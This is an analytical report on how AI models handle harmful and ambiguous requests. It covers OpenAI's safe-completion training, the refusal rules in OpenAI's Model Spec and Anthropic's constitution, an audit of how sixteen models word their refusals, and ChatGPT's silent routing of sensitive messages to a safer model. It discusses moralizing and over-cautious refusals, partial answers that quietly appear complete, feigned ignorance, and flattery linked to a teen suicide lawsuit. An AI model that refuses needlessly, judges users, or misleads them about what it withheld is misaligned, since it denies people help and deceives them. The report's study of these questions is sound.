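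The scoring scale explains most of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests. A bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by adding advice to its refusals, without giving a malicious user anything they wanted. The averages also cover slightly different requests for each model, because they exclude each model's unsafe answers.

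The team then measured how harmful the remaining unsafe answers were. A grader that did not have OpenAI's policy rated the potential harm in each as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how serious and how likely it was. In both pairs, and for all three kinds of request, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were less severe. This makes sense because a model that has learned to stay general tends to reveal less when it misjudges a request.

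The clearest figures come from 620 biology requests, most of them chosen because a detailed answer could help someone cause biological harm. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% moderate, 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's, and o3 also gave unsafe answers more often. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these requests, so some of the gap between o3 and GPT-5 may come from differences other than safe-completion training. The safe-completion model in that comparison scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

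OpenAI also recruited outside reviewers, because a company's own automated graders are not ideal judges of its models. For each of 2,000 requests on illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the answers without knowing which model had written which. OpenAI did not show them its policy, so they relied on their own sense of what was harmful.

| Human rating | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
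|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety score (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Share of comparisons judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The safety gains are small on average, though the share of answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The difference in helpfulness is much larger. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they also tended to favour the safe-completion models.

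These results support OpenAI's main claim that, at least for the models it tested, training a model to write a safe answer made it more useful than training it to refuse, with no overall loss of safety. They are much weaker evidence of how well users understand the answers they receive. Reviewers saw two replies side by side, so they could notice what one had left out by reading the other. They rated safety, helpfulness and the balance between them, but not whether a reply looked complete.

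### Whether the model has to mention what it leaves out

Of the three responses a model can choose under safe-completion training, only refusal with redirection requires it to decline openly and give a reason. The definition of the restricted answer asks for general guidance within the safety rules, but doesn't ask the model to tell the user that those rules have limited the answer. Likewise, the paper's introduction specifies "a clear refusal" for strictly unsafe requests, but only harmless content for dual-use requests.

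The paper's two sample answers from models with the new training both say openly what the model won't do. One is GPT-5's reply to the firework question. The other, from the supervised stage, answers a user who asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The reply says that it can't give advice on taking things without paying, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for a pair. In both cases, however, the model had concluded in its reasoning that it should refuse, so the samples illustrate refusal with redirection. The paper has no sample of a restricted answer, where the model could choose whether to mention that it had left something out. Still, OpenAI's choice of the firework reply to advertise the method suggests that it regards openness as good practice.

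The reward counts openness only as part of indirect helpfulness, which covers refusals and alternatives. An answer can also score high on helpfulness directly, by doing enough of what the user asked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general answer rates 0.7 for direct help and 0.3 for indirect help. Adding "I've left out the details for safety reasons" might raise the indirect rating to 0.5. If the helpfulness score is the higher of the two, it stays at 0.7 and the added sentence doesn't increase the reward. Yuan and colleagues don't give an exact rule for combining the ratings, but they write that a high rating on either is enough.

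The helpfulness grader prompt that the team used in its tests similarly gives 3 points to an answer that "partially addresses the user's question", whether or not the answer states that it is partial.

An answer can therefore score well on both safety and helpfulness and still mislead. Suppose a car owner, worried about recent thefts, asks exactly how thieves are getting into a particular model. The rules allow an overview of well-known methods, so the assistant describes unlocked doors, stolen keys and tow trucks but leaves out the electronic technique that thieves are actually using on that model. The answer scores high on safety because it contains nothing a thief could use, and high on helpfulness because it is relevant and clear. The owner buys a steering lock, believing the list covered the main risks.

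Neither score measures what the owner believes after reading the answer. The safety score penalizes what an answer contains, so leaving something out can raise it but never lower it. A helpfulness grader could notice that the answer is thin, but might equally mistake a fluent overview for a full answer and give it the top score. That would reward the model for making a partial answer look complete. The paper doesn't test for this, but participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment made a similar judgment, rating partial answers slightly more transparent than explained refusals.

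The answer to the car owner could include one sentence saying that it leaves out some current methods and that a dealer or insurer may know more. This would reveal nothing useful to a thief. There are still reasonable arguments for leaving disclosure optional. Every answer leaves something out, and noting each omission would be tiresome. A person who asks for an overview and gets one also hasn't been misled. But neither argument covers the car owner, who asked for specifics. A note might also show a malicious user what to press for, but OpenAI can't rely much on this argument, because its models already tell users when they refuse the most dangerous requests.

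Other researchers have addressed this more directly with *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering a model's replies. It keeps the point at which the model refuses and adds explanations and alternatives to the refusal. The paper contrasts this approach with those that replace refusals with safe content. OpenAI could get a similar result by making disclosure part of the score for restricted answers. Its written rules for model behaviour could also call for disclosure, but the reward in OpenAI's paper doesn't check for it.

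### The method since GPT-5

OpenAI used safe-completion training across the GPT-5 family. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the models, the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests about violent and non-violent illicit behaviour, which OpenAI credits to the new training. The fast version did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual exploitation failures to be mild. These declines suggest that the training helps most with ambiguous requests, as expected from its design.

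The test behind these results uses a measure OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", which is how often a model avoids producing content that the company's policies forbid. It was still the main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, where GPT-5.6 performed about as well as earlier reasoning models in every category except gore. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports progress on the requests that safe-completion was meant for. On deliberately difficult conversations about non-violent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.934 and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.997. For violent illicit behaviour, the score rose from 0.901 to 0.959. But a model that refused everything would score a perfect 1, so these scores don't measure how much help users received.

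OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) now uses "Safe Completions" as the heading for its main safety results and "safe completion rate" as the name of the main measure. The measure checks that the model's responses and actions are not disallowed, which is close to the old "not_unsafe" test. Although the new name suggests that the model has completed something, a bare refusal would still pass.

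OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while being more helpful on legitimate ones, and that it was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. The company also applies safe-completion training to agents, grading what the model does as well as what it writes. It applies the training to users under 18 too, with stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders. A teenager who asked for a fasting plan might get a more cautious reply than an adult.

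Refusal remains part of OpenAI's safety training, and its role has grown for some risks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyberattack safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same message can therefore get different treatment depending on who sends it, which partly moves away from judging the answer alone.

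Outside tests show that the models' behaviour varies by subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of biology requests, GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of dual-use requests outright and partly answered 6.8%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 27.2% and partly answered 21.3%. Biology was one of OpenAI's main arguments for replacing refusals with safe general answers, yet GPT-5.5, a leading OpenAI model, refused most of these requests. The company may have decided that the risk justified refusing, since it now treats its strongest models as highly capable in biology.

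A low refusal rate can also make a model look less safe than it is. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found that the model answered 99% of safe biology requests and refused 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90%. The refusal rate doesn't show whether the model's replies to the remaining third of high-risk requests contained dangerous detail or only harmless generalities.

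Restricted answers also seem to be hard for models to write. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models on requests that combine images and text. The GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, but it averaged only 7.9%. The larger models in the test still tended either to answer or to refuse.

The most direct independent test is *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-5.4 to write 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers of 20 models. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the combined measure of safety and helpfulness, with 0.56 out of 1 against an average of 0.42. This is some outside support for OpenAI's approach, though GPT-5.4 had written the requests it was tested on, and the grader was one of the 20 models.

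In about a quarter of the sets of reworded dual-use requests, the models answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. GPT-5.4's scores suggest that it too gave unsafe answers after small changes in wording, so the weakness in the firework example remains. When Uppaal and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely and asked how a model should respond, it more often recognized that it should limit its answer or refuse, even though it had included dangerous detail when writing its own answers.

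The study also compared answers that discussed the risky topic in general terms with answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it. The grader judged 58% of the general answers unsafe, compared with 19% of the redirected ones and 52% of direct answers to the original request. Models may give general answers to harder requests, so these differences don't prove that generality is the cause. Still, general answers can reveal mechanisms and weak points without giving instructions, and OpenAI's restricted answer calls for this kind of reply.

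This weakens the case for the unannounced partial answer, which users in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred. On this evidence, moving to a safer task, as GPT-5 did with the firework question, is the better way to prevent harm. Uppaal and colleagues did not record whether the redirected answers mentioned the change of task, so their results support redirection, but not specifically the unannounced kind.

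## Company rules on declining, and what sixteen models do

OpenAI's written rules for its models and Anthropic's rules for Claude both cover whether a model should tell users what it has left out, which the reward in safe-completion training doesn't check. Both companies want their assistants to be open about declining and not to moralize. Li and colleagues audited how models from these two companies and four other developers word their refusals, so the rules can be compared with what the models do.

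### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave and includes many sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. The rules and examples below come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. On 18 August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should handle false premises. OpenAI mentions no change to how models should refuse adults, though the new section's title suggests that it is relevant.

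In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec a target as well as a description, and does not claim that its models already meet it perfectly.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can give them standing instructions that users can't see, and these may conflict with what a user asks. OpenAI tells its models not to follow these instructions silently if that would mislead the user, unless the developer has explicitly marked them as confidential. In its example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI approves a reply that says it can't answer in miles and then gives the distance as about 150 million kilometres. It rejects a bare refusal as unhelpful, and it rejects giving the distance in kilometres without mentioning the conflict as misleading.

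OpenAI accepts the announced redirection and rejects both the direct refusal and the unannounced redirection, even though only a unit of length is at stake.

OpenAI also tells models to be explicit when they cannot carry out an instruction, and then to follow the remaining instructions. This rule appears in a passage about the limits of a model's abilities, so it doesn't settle what a model should do when it could answer but won't.

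OpenAI's strictest disclosure rule covers omissions required by law. When local law forces a model to leave out content that the Spec would otherwise allow, every affected reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The rule on dangerous information doesn't require this notice, so users might not be told that the model left something out. When a request has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral, factual information without step-by-step detail, and it may gently suggest alternatives.

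An unannounced partial answer often does no harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The approved reply lists common methods without explaining in detail how to carry them out, and it includes no notice of the omission. The owner only needs to recognize the methods and has no use for the instructions.

The case of the car owner whose assistant left out the electronic technique thieves were using is harder. By default, OpenAI forbids lying by omission, which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Leaving out the technique would fit that definition. But OpenAI's rules on dangerous information override this default. If a model can't give a straightforward answer without revealing something dangerous, it should answer as if it did not know.

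OpenAI limits the exception by ranking the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the confidential information. A model following this order should tell the car owner that there are things it won't discuss, and should not pretend its list is complete. OpenAI expects to need the exception only in rare cases, mostly when someone is trying to trick a model into revealing confidential information.

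OpenAI's example is a person who describes mixing three chemicals in a certain order and asks whether the model knows of any use for this. A refusal would confirm that the mixture is dangerous, so in the approved reply the model claims not to know of any. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission. Most people would simply call it a lie, since the model is denying something it knows. A company may be right to allow this to keep someone from making a chemical weapon, but the exception would be hard to defend if models applied it to ordinary questions.

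The Spec doesn't always call for an explicit refusal. In another example, a developer has set up the model as a maths tutor that gives hints and never the full solution, and a student orders it to solve the problem step by step. In the approved reply, the model starts on the problem with a hint and doesn't mention that the full solution is off limits. This is unlikely to mislead the student, who can see that the solution is missing. In the example closest to the water fast, a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without other people noticing. In the approved reply, the model expresses sympathy, calls starvation unhealthy and unsustainable, and asks whether it can suggest other approaches. It never states that it won't answer, but the user can easily infer this.

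### Reasons and tone in the Spec

OpenAI doesn't require a reason with every refusal. When a user asks how to multiply a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen, OpenAI approves a one-line apology and refusal because it considers a hard refusal appropriate for malicious intent. When a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, the approved reply explains in half a sentence that the instructions could cause real-world harm.

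In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who reads erotica with their wife asks why the model won't help write some. OpenAI rejects both a bare refusal and a short speech about the good reasons for restricting such content. In the approved reply, the model explains that OpenAI's policies currently prohibit it, adds that the company has called this an area worth exploring, and offers to help with characters and plot. The user learns that the decision was OpenAI's and may change, whereas a moral argument would have suggested that the model disapproved of the couple.

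OpenAI says a model that declines to help with something illegal may mention the law and the likely consequences, but without being "judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user for asking". The model should not question people about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. When a request is acceptable, it should answer without moralizing first. For example, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to begin with the ethics of selling tobacco.

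OpenAI says it designed the Spec partly to avoid paternalism. It makes as many of its instructions as possible into defaults that a user can override through the context of a request. But no user or developer can override the restrictions on dangerous information.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It has fewer fixed rules than the Spec and explains more of the reasoning behind them, but its guidance on declining is direct. Claude should be transparent whenever it declines, though it doesn't always have to give its reasons. It must not give a watered-down result while pretending to have done the job properly, which Anthropic treats as a form of dishonesty.

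Claude may help with part of a task or suggest a safer route to the same goal, but it should not do something other than what the user requested unless the user asks for that. This rules out the unannounced meal plan, because Claude would be both hiding a refusal and carrying out a task nobody had set. It may also rule out the announced redirection in the water-fast example, where the assistant says no and then writes a week of lighter meals unasked. Offering the meals and waiting for an answer would fit Anthropic's wording better. OpenAI is more permissive. In its example of a request for a sexually explicit story, the approved reply declines to be explicit and goes straight into a tamer version.

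The two companies agree on the main points. Neither wants a model to mislead users about whether it has declined, and neither requires it to explain why. They are also close on tone, since the faults Anthropic lists in an over-cautious assistant include lecturing people who haven't asked for moral guidance, assuming bad intent on thin evidence and adding needless caveats.

The companies' rules differ most over how much a business that builds on the model can hide from users. Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere, and businesses can't switch this off. OpenAI's rules ban the model from quietly applying instructions, but a developer can avoid the ban by marking them confidential, and can override the default against misleading users with explicit instructions. In OpenAI's example, a developer doesn't want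 users to know that its chatbot runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is that the chatbot isn't sure. OpenAI adds that a developer who uses its models to mislead people may be breaking its usage policies, but it treats that as a matter between itself and the developer, and the user still gets the false answer.

Anthropic also asks Claude basically never to lie, and expects it to protect sensitive information by declining to share it. OpenAI's instruction to answer as if the model did not know goes further. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude would have to refuse the question about the three chemicals or give a true reply that reveals nothing sensitive.

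### How Li and colleagues coded the answers

Li and colleagues audited twelve models but counted them as sixteen, because they ran four both with and without extended reasoning. They gave each of the sixteen 200 harmful prompts, which produced 3,200 answers. Of the prompts, 132 came from SORRY-Bench, a test set of unsafe requests, and 68 from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, to sort the prompts into 14 kinds of harm, and kept only those it labelled unsafe.

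The team coded each answer in three layers.

- Action: whether the answer delivers all, part or none of what the user asked for. Only the content counts. A model that announces a refusal and then does the task has complied.
- Reason: whether a refusal gives no reason, cites the model's inability, cites its rules or policies, or cites harm, illegality or wrongdoing. Where a refusal gives several reasons, the label follows the one nearest to the words of refusal.
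- Wording: whether the refusal is explicit or implicit, and which of eleven other features it has, such as an apology, a hedge, an expression of sympathy, a statement that the request is wrong, or an alternative.

The second and third layers apply only to answers that give the user none of what they asked for. The explained refusal in the water-fast example ("I won't write a plan for this. A week without food can do serious harm") would count as non-compliance with an ethical reason and explicit wording, but not as calling the request wrong.

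GPT-5.5 labelled the answers. To check its work, two of the researchers independently labelled 100 answers by hand. They agreed on every label for action and reason and on nearly every feature of wording, though they had an advantage over outsiders because they had worked on the coding scheme. They settled their few disagreements and compared the result with GPT-5.5's labels. The model matched them on action in 95 of the 100 cases. Of the 77 refusals, it matched them on the reason in 72 and on explicitness in 76.

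GPT-5.5 was less reliable on some features. It disagreed with the humans in 13 of the 77 refusals over whether the model had supplied an alternative. It did worse still on what Li and colleagues call normative suggestion, where a refusal recommends another course of action as morally better. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 cases of this that the humans had marked, so the figures for that feature deserve little weight. On action, reason and explicitness, the two judges agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the humans.

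The team repeated the exercise in August 2026 with thirteen of the sixteen models and 262 prompts, about half of them new. The rates for the features of wording changed by only about three percentage points on average, so the findings don't seem to depend on one set of prompts.

### Most refusals were open

The models delivered none of what the user had asked for in 77% of the 3,200 answers, complied in full in 17%, and complied in part in 4%. In most of the remaining cases, the provider's safety filter blocked the request and the user received no reply from the model. These blocks were most common with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, at 9.5% each.

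About 90% of the refusals were explicit. The table shows the main features of each model's refusals as percentages. It omits the four reasoning versions, which mostly behaved like their counterparts.

| Model | Explicit | Ethical reason | Calls request wrong | Offers alternative | Supplies alternative | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 73 | 55 | 52 | 66 | 40 |
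| GPT-5.3 | 98 | 87 | 61 | 85 | 39 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 80 | 89 | 88 | 76 | 42 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 | 89 | 78 | 56 | 35 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 92 | 82 | 71 | 44 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 75 | 91 | 13 | 67 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 94 | 77 | 78 | 56 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 21 | 11 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 18 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69 | 87 | 84 | 57 | 59 | 14 |
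| Qwen3-32B | 78 | 75 | 72 | 52 | 45 | 61 |

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the audit made 96% or more of their refusals explicit, so they followed at least their makers' rules on openness.

Unannounced steering, where a model holds back without saying so, could make up at most about one answer in eight. Implicit refusals are about 8% of all answers, and partial answers are another 4%. The true share of unannounced steering must be smaller, because users would recognize many of the implicit refusals as refusals. Well over half of the implicit refusals came from the Qwen models, made by Alibaba.

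But most of the prompts were plainly harmful, and there is little reason for a model to disguise a refusal to help with a violent crime. Unannounced partial answers are more likely when a request is ambiguous, and the audit included few ambiguous requests. The closest category is specialized advice, which covers medical, legal and financial questions and contained just ten of the 200 prompts. Models declined these prompts 47% of the time, compared with 95% for violent crime. GPT-4o declined two of the ten and Llama 3.1 70B declined eight. Ten prompts are too few to show how assistants usually handle a question like the one about fasting.

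The coding would also count a deliberately weak answer as full compliance if the judge took it for a genuine attempt. Anthropic's rule against watered-down work forbids such answers. Testing for them would mean comparing what a model wrote with what it could have written.

### Giving reasons and passing judgment

The models gave an ethical reason in about 70% of their refusals, gave no reason in 23%, cited their rules in 6% and cited inability in 1%. The refusals without reasons came mostly from three older models, GPT-4o and two Llama models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and nearly three-quarters of those were the same sentence, an apology and a statement that it couldn't assist with the request. When these three models are excluded, about 84% of refusals included an ethical reason.

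Li and colleagues interpret this as models blaming the user's request rather than their own guidelines or limits. That is true of some ethical reasons but not others. The coding scheme counts telling an adult that a week without food can do serious harm as an ethical reason, but this warning blames nobody and gives the person a claim they can check.

The column for refusals that call the request wrong is a better measure of judgment. It includes only refusals that describe the request or the intention behind it as harmful, inappropriate, illegal or the like. Naming a forbidden type of content is not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 called the request wrong in 82% of its refusals, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 91% and GPT-5.3 in 61%. GPT-5.3 gave an ethical reason in 87% of its refusals, so at least a quarter of them gave an ethical reason without calling the request wrong.

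In *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, the linguist Michele Zappavigna (2026) treats chatbot refusals as a form of moral regulation. Li and colleagues cite her for the point that moralizing refusals explicitly present the user's request as improper or unacceptable. A user who gets such a reply is both turned down and judged for asking, which is unpleasant and, if the request was innocent, also unfounded.

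It is less clear whether this breaks the companies' rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against shaming or lecturing people, and rates of 61% and 82% look bad by that standard. But many of the prompts asked for help with things like violent crime or the sexual exploitation of children, and calling those wrong is hardly preachy. The rules matter more for people like the adult asking about a fast or the user asking about erotica, and the high rates are worrying mainly if models respond to them the same way.

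Models don't seem to reserve their condemnation for the worst requests. Li and colleagues found that refusals of sexual and violent requests were not the most judgmental. Refusals concerning self-harm were the gentlest, but they still called the request wrong about 40% of the time.

Sympathy could be misplaced too. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that replies like this treat the request as a symptom and so carry much the same judgment as open condemnation. That may be true for a crime novelist, but the referral might be the most useful sentence in the reply for someone who was having such thoughts, and the model can't distinguish between the two.

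Models rarely give company policy as the reason for refusing. Only 3% of GPT-5.3's refusals cited it, although the approved reply in OpenAI's example about erotica does. Li and colleagues regard citing policy as a way of avoiding responsibility, because the model presents the limit as an outside constraint. This criticism has some merit when the request is for help with a murder. But when a company restricts something lawful that adults may reasonably want, its policy is the true reason, and users are better off knowing it. They can then raise their disagreement with the company or find a service with different rules.

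### Fewer apologies, more alternatives

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. The change was gradual, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both at 40%. Not every model fits this pattern. Qwen3-32B still apologized in 61% of its refusals, and the Llama models, from 2024, never did. OpenAI's own sample refusals often begin with "Sorry", so its newer models apologize less often than the examples in its rules.

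Li and colleagues see a loss of tact here and ask whether the companies intended it. Other softeners haven't replaced the apology. The judge found no hedged refusals from any of the sixteen models, and only about 3% of refusals gave an explanation before declining.

The missing apologies may matter less than they seem to. GPT-4o apologized nearly every time but hardly ever gave a reason or an alternative, and participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment liked such bare refusals least. GPT-5.3 hardly ever apologizes, but it usually explains itself and offers something else. The missing hedges are arguably an advantage, since "I may not be able to do that" leaves the user unsure whether the model has refused. Li and colleagues also take their standard of tact from research on everyday refusals, such as turning down an invitation, and few people would apologize or hedge when refusing to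 help with a stabbing.

Most users probably care more about what they get besides the refusal. Models offered an alternative in 55% of refusals and supplied one in 39%. Some refusals did both, so the figures can't be added. The 55% is generous because it includes routine closing lines that invite the user to ask about something else. The 39% includes only refusals that gave the user actual content, though Li and colleagues did not rate how useful that content was.

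OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied an alternative in 7% of its refusals and GPT-5 in 66%, which fits the arrival of safe-completion training with GPT-5. GPT-5.3 supplied one in only 39%, but offered to write one in 85%, up from 52% for GPT-5. Asking first spares users an alternative they don't want, such as a meal plan, but users who want it have to send another message. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually writes out the alternative and seldom asks first.

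Li and colleagues judged tact from the text of the replies alone, so they can't tell whether a style of refusal affects users' trust or shame, or whether they argue with the limit. An experiment could show people the same refusal, reason and alternative, but add an apology for some and a sentence calling the request wrong for others. It would need to let them write back, because someone who feels accused may reword a harmless question until the model gives in, or may stop asking for help.

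## ChatGPT's unannounced switch to a more cautious model

A company can also steer a conversation by changing which model responds. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT that sends messages on sensitive subjects to a more cautious model than the one the user chose. ChatGPT did not display a notice of the switch, and many paying subscribers were furious when they found out.

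### How the dispute began

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the campaign to keep the older model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o that day and brought it back after protests. Many users valued its conversational warmth, but OpenAI had reason to worry about the model. In April the company had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. By early September, the parents of a 16-year-old in California had sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will add new safety features to ChatGPT after criticism*. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises weighed heavily on the company.

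On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the person had picked. OpenAI said that reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. The change was one of several improvements OpenAI planned for the next 120 days.

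Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive explained how the company balanced safety against freedom in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI's internal phrase was "Treat our adult users like adults". For example, ChatGPT might not flirt by default, but it should flirt with an adult who asked it to. Teenagers would get stricter rules. OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT and, if in doubt, treat them as under 18.

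By the last weekend of September, people who had chosen GPT-4o were complaining that another model was answering some of their messages. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X that OpenAI had started testing a safety router.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what users inferred

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read weblog, reproduced Turley's statement. Together with the 2 September announcement, it gives this picture of the router:

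1. The user chooses a model, such as GPT-4o, and sends a message.
2. The system checks whether the conversation touches on something sensitive or emotional.
3. If it does, the system may pass that message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects.
4. Later messages go to the chosen model again, unless the system flags them too.
5. If the user asks which model is active, ChatGPT names it.

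Turley did not mention any notice to users, and The Decoder reported that they got none. The 2 September announcement had given acute distress as its example, but Turley widened the stated scope to "sensitive and emotional topics", which could cover a large share of personal conversations. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* also quoted Turley describing the test as a way to learn from real-world use before a wider rollout.

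Users who tested ChatGPT found that it switched some messages to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". A technical review by a user called Lex found that this model often answered harmless emotional or personal messages. Questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness also triggered the switch. A second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", seemed to handle requests that might involve something illegal.

Several people reproduced the switch, so it is reasonable to believe it happened on messages that showed no distress. Their explanations for it are weaker, because outsiders could see which model answered but had to guess what triggered the change. OpenAI's posts mention neither the two labels nor a router for legal questions.

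### Users' complaints and OpenAI's reasons

Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes a user who objected to "silent overrides" and called the model picker, the menu for choosing a model, "basically UI theater". Users couldn't turn the router off, which Nield compares to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, one user had already compared the company to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

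Altman's essay made this complaint harder to dismiss. He had proposed sorting users by age and giving adults more freedom, but the router sorted messages by subject and gave adults no way to opt out. OpenAI could reply that Altman had promised freedom only as far as it caused no harm. This would justify rerouting a person in crisis much better than rerouting someone who is sad about a breakup.

Wu's study gives some idea of how common each complaint was. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts published between August 2025 and March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to disclose, explain or answer for its decisions. In about 21%, they opposed changes to the model's behaviour, a category that includes routing, and in 20% they wanted more control over which model they used.

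Half of the posts demanding control over the choice of model appealed to users' rights, compared with only 15% of the posts opposing changes to the model's behaviour. Of these, 39% argued that the alternatives were not good enough, so much of the anger at routing may have been about getting a worse answer, which a notice would not have fixed.

These figures describe campaigners, not ChatGPT's users in general, because all the posts came from 6,270 accounts. Wu has so far compared the software's labels with a person's only for the reasons users gave, on 200 posts, and not for their demands.

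OpenAI has good reasons to override the user's choice. Someone in a crisis may have picked GPT-4o because it is agreeable, and that agreeableness could make it dangerous at that moment. If the router kept the user on GPT-4o, it would fail the people OpenAI built it for. But these reasons don't explain why ChatGPT should switch silently, and OpenAI's announcements give no reason for that.

Turley compared the router to the one that sends hard questions to a reasoning model, which suggests that he saw the switch as routine. The comparison works for people who use GPT-5's automatic mode, because they have left the choice of model to OpenAI, but not for subscribers who selected GPT-4o from a menu.

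### A refusal outside the reply

Someone who asks for a fasting plan and gets a reply about lentil soup can at least see that the reply is odd. When the router switches models, ChatGPT declines the user's menu choice of GPT-4o, but the reply may still be complete, honest and useful, so the user may not notice.

Rules about a model's wording don't cover this kind of steering. The cautious model can fully follow OpenAI's Model Spec while the user believes that GPT-4o is answering. Turley said the goal of routing was to give answers that match the Model Spec. An audit of replies would also miss the switch unless it recorded which model wrote each one.

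OpenAI was partly open about the switch. It announced the plan nearly four weeks before Turley's statement, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This is more open than the Model Spec requires of chatbots that other companies build on OpenAI's models. But only users who already suspected a switch would have reason to ask.

Suppose a woman has used GPT-4o for months to talk through a divorce. One evening she writes that she can't stop crying, and the reply is noticeably more formal and suggests contacting a professional. The next reply sounds like GPT-4o again. If she hasn't read about the router, she may think she said something wrong or the assistant is having a bad day, and neither thought would lead her to ask which model had answered.

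Even if she does ask, she may not learn which model wrote the formal reply. The router works message by message, so a different model may be active by the time she asks, and Turley promised only that ChatGPT would name the active model. Lex's tests also suggest that a question about the assistant's identity might itself trigger a switch.

A notice would also help OpenAI find its mistakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) confirms that ChatGPT was sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. In a footnote on measuring how common such conversations are, OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, much as a medical test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

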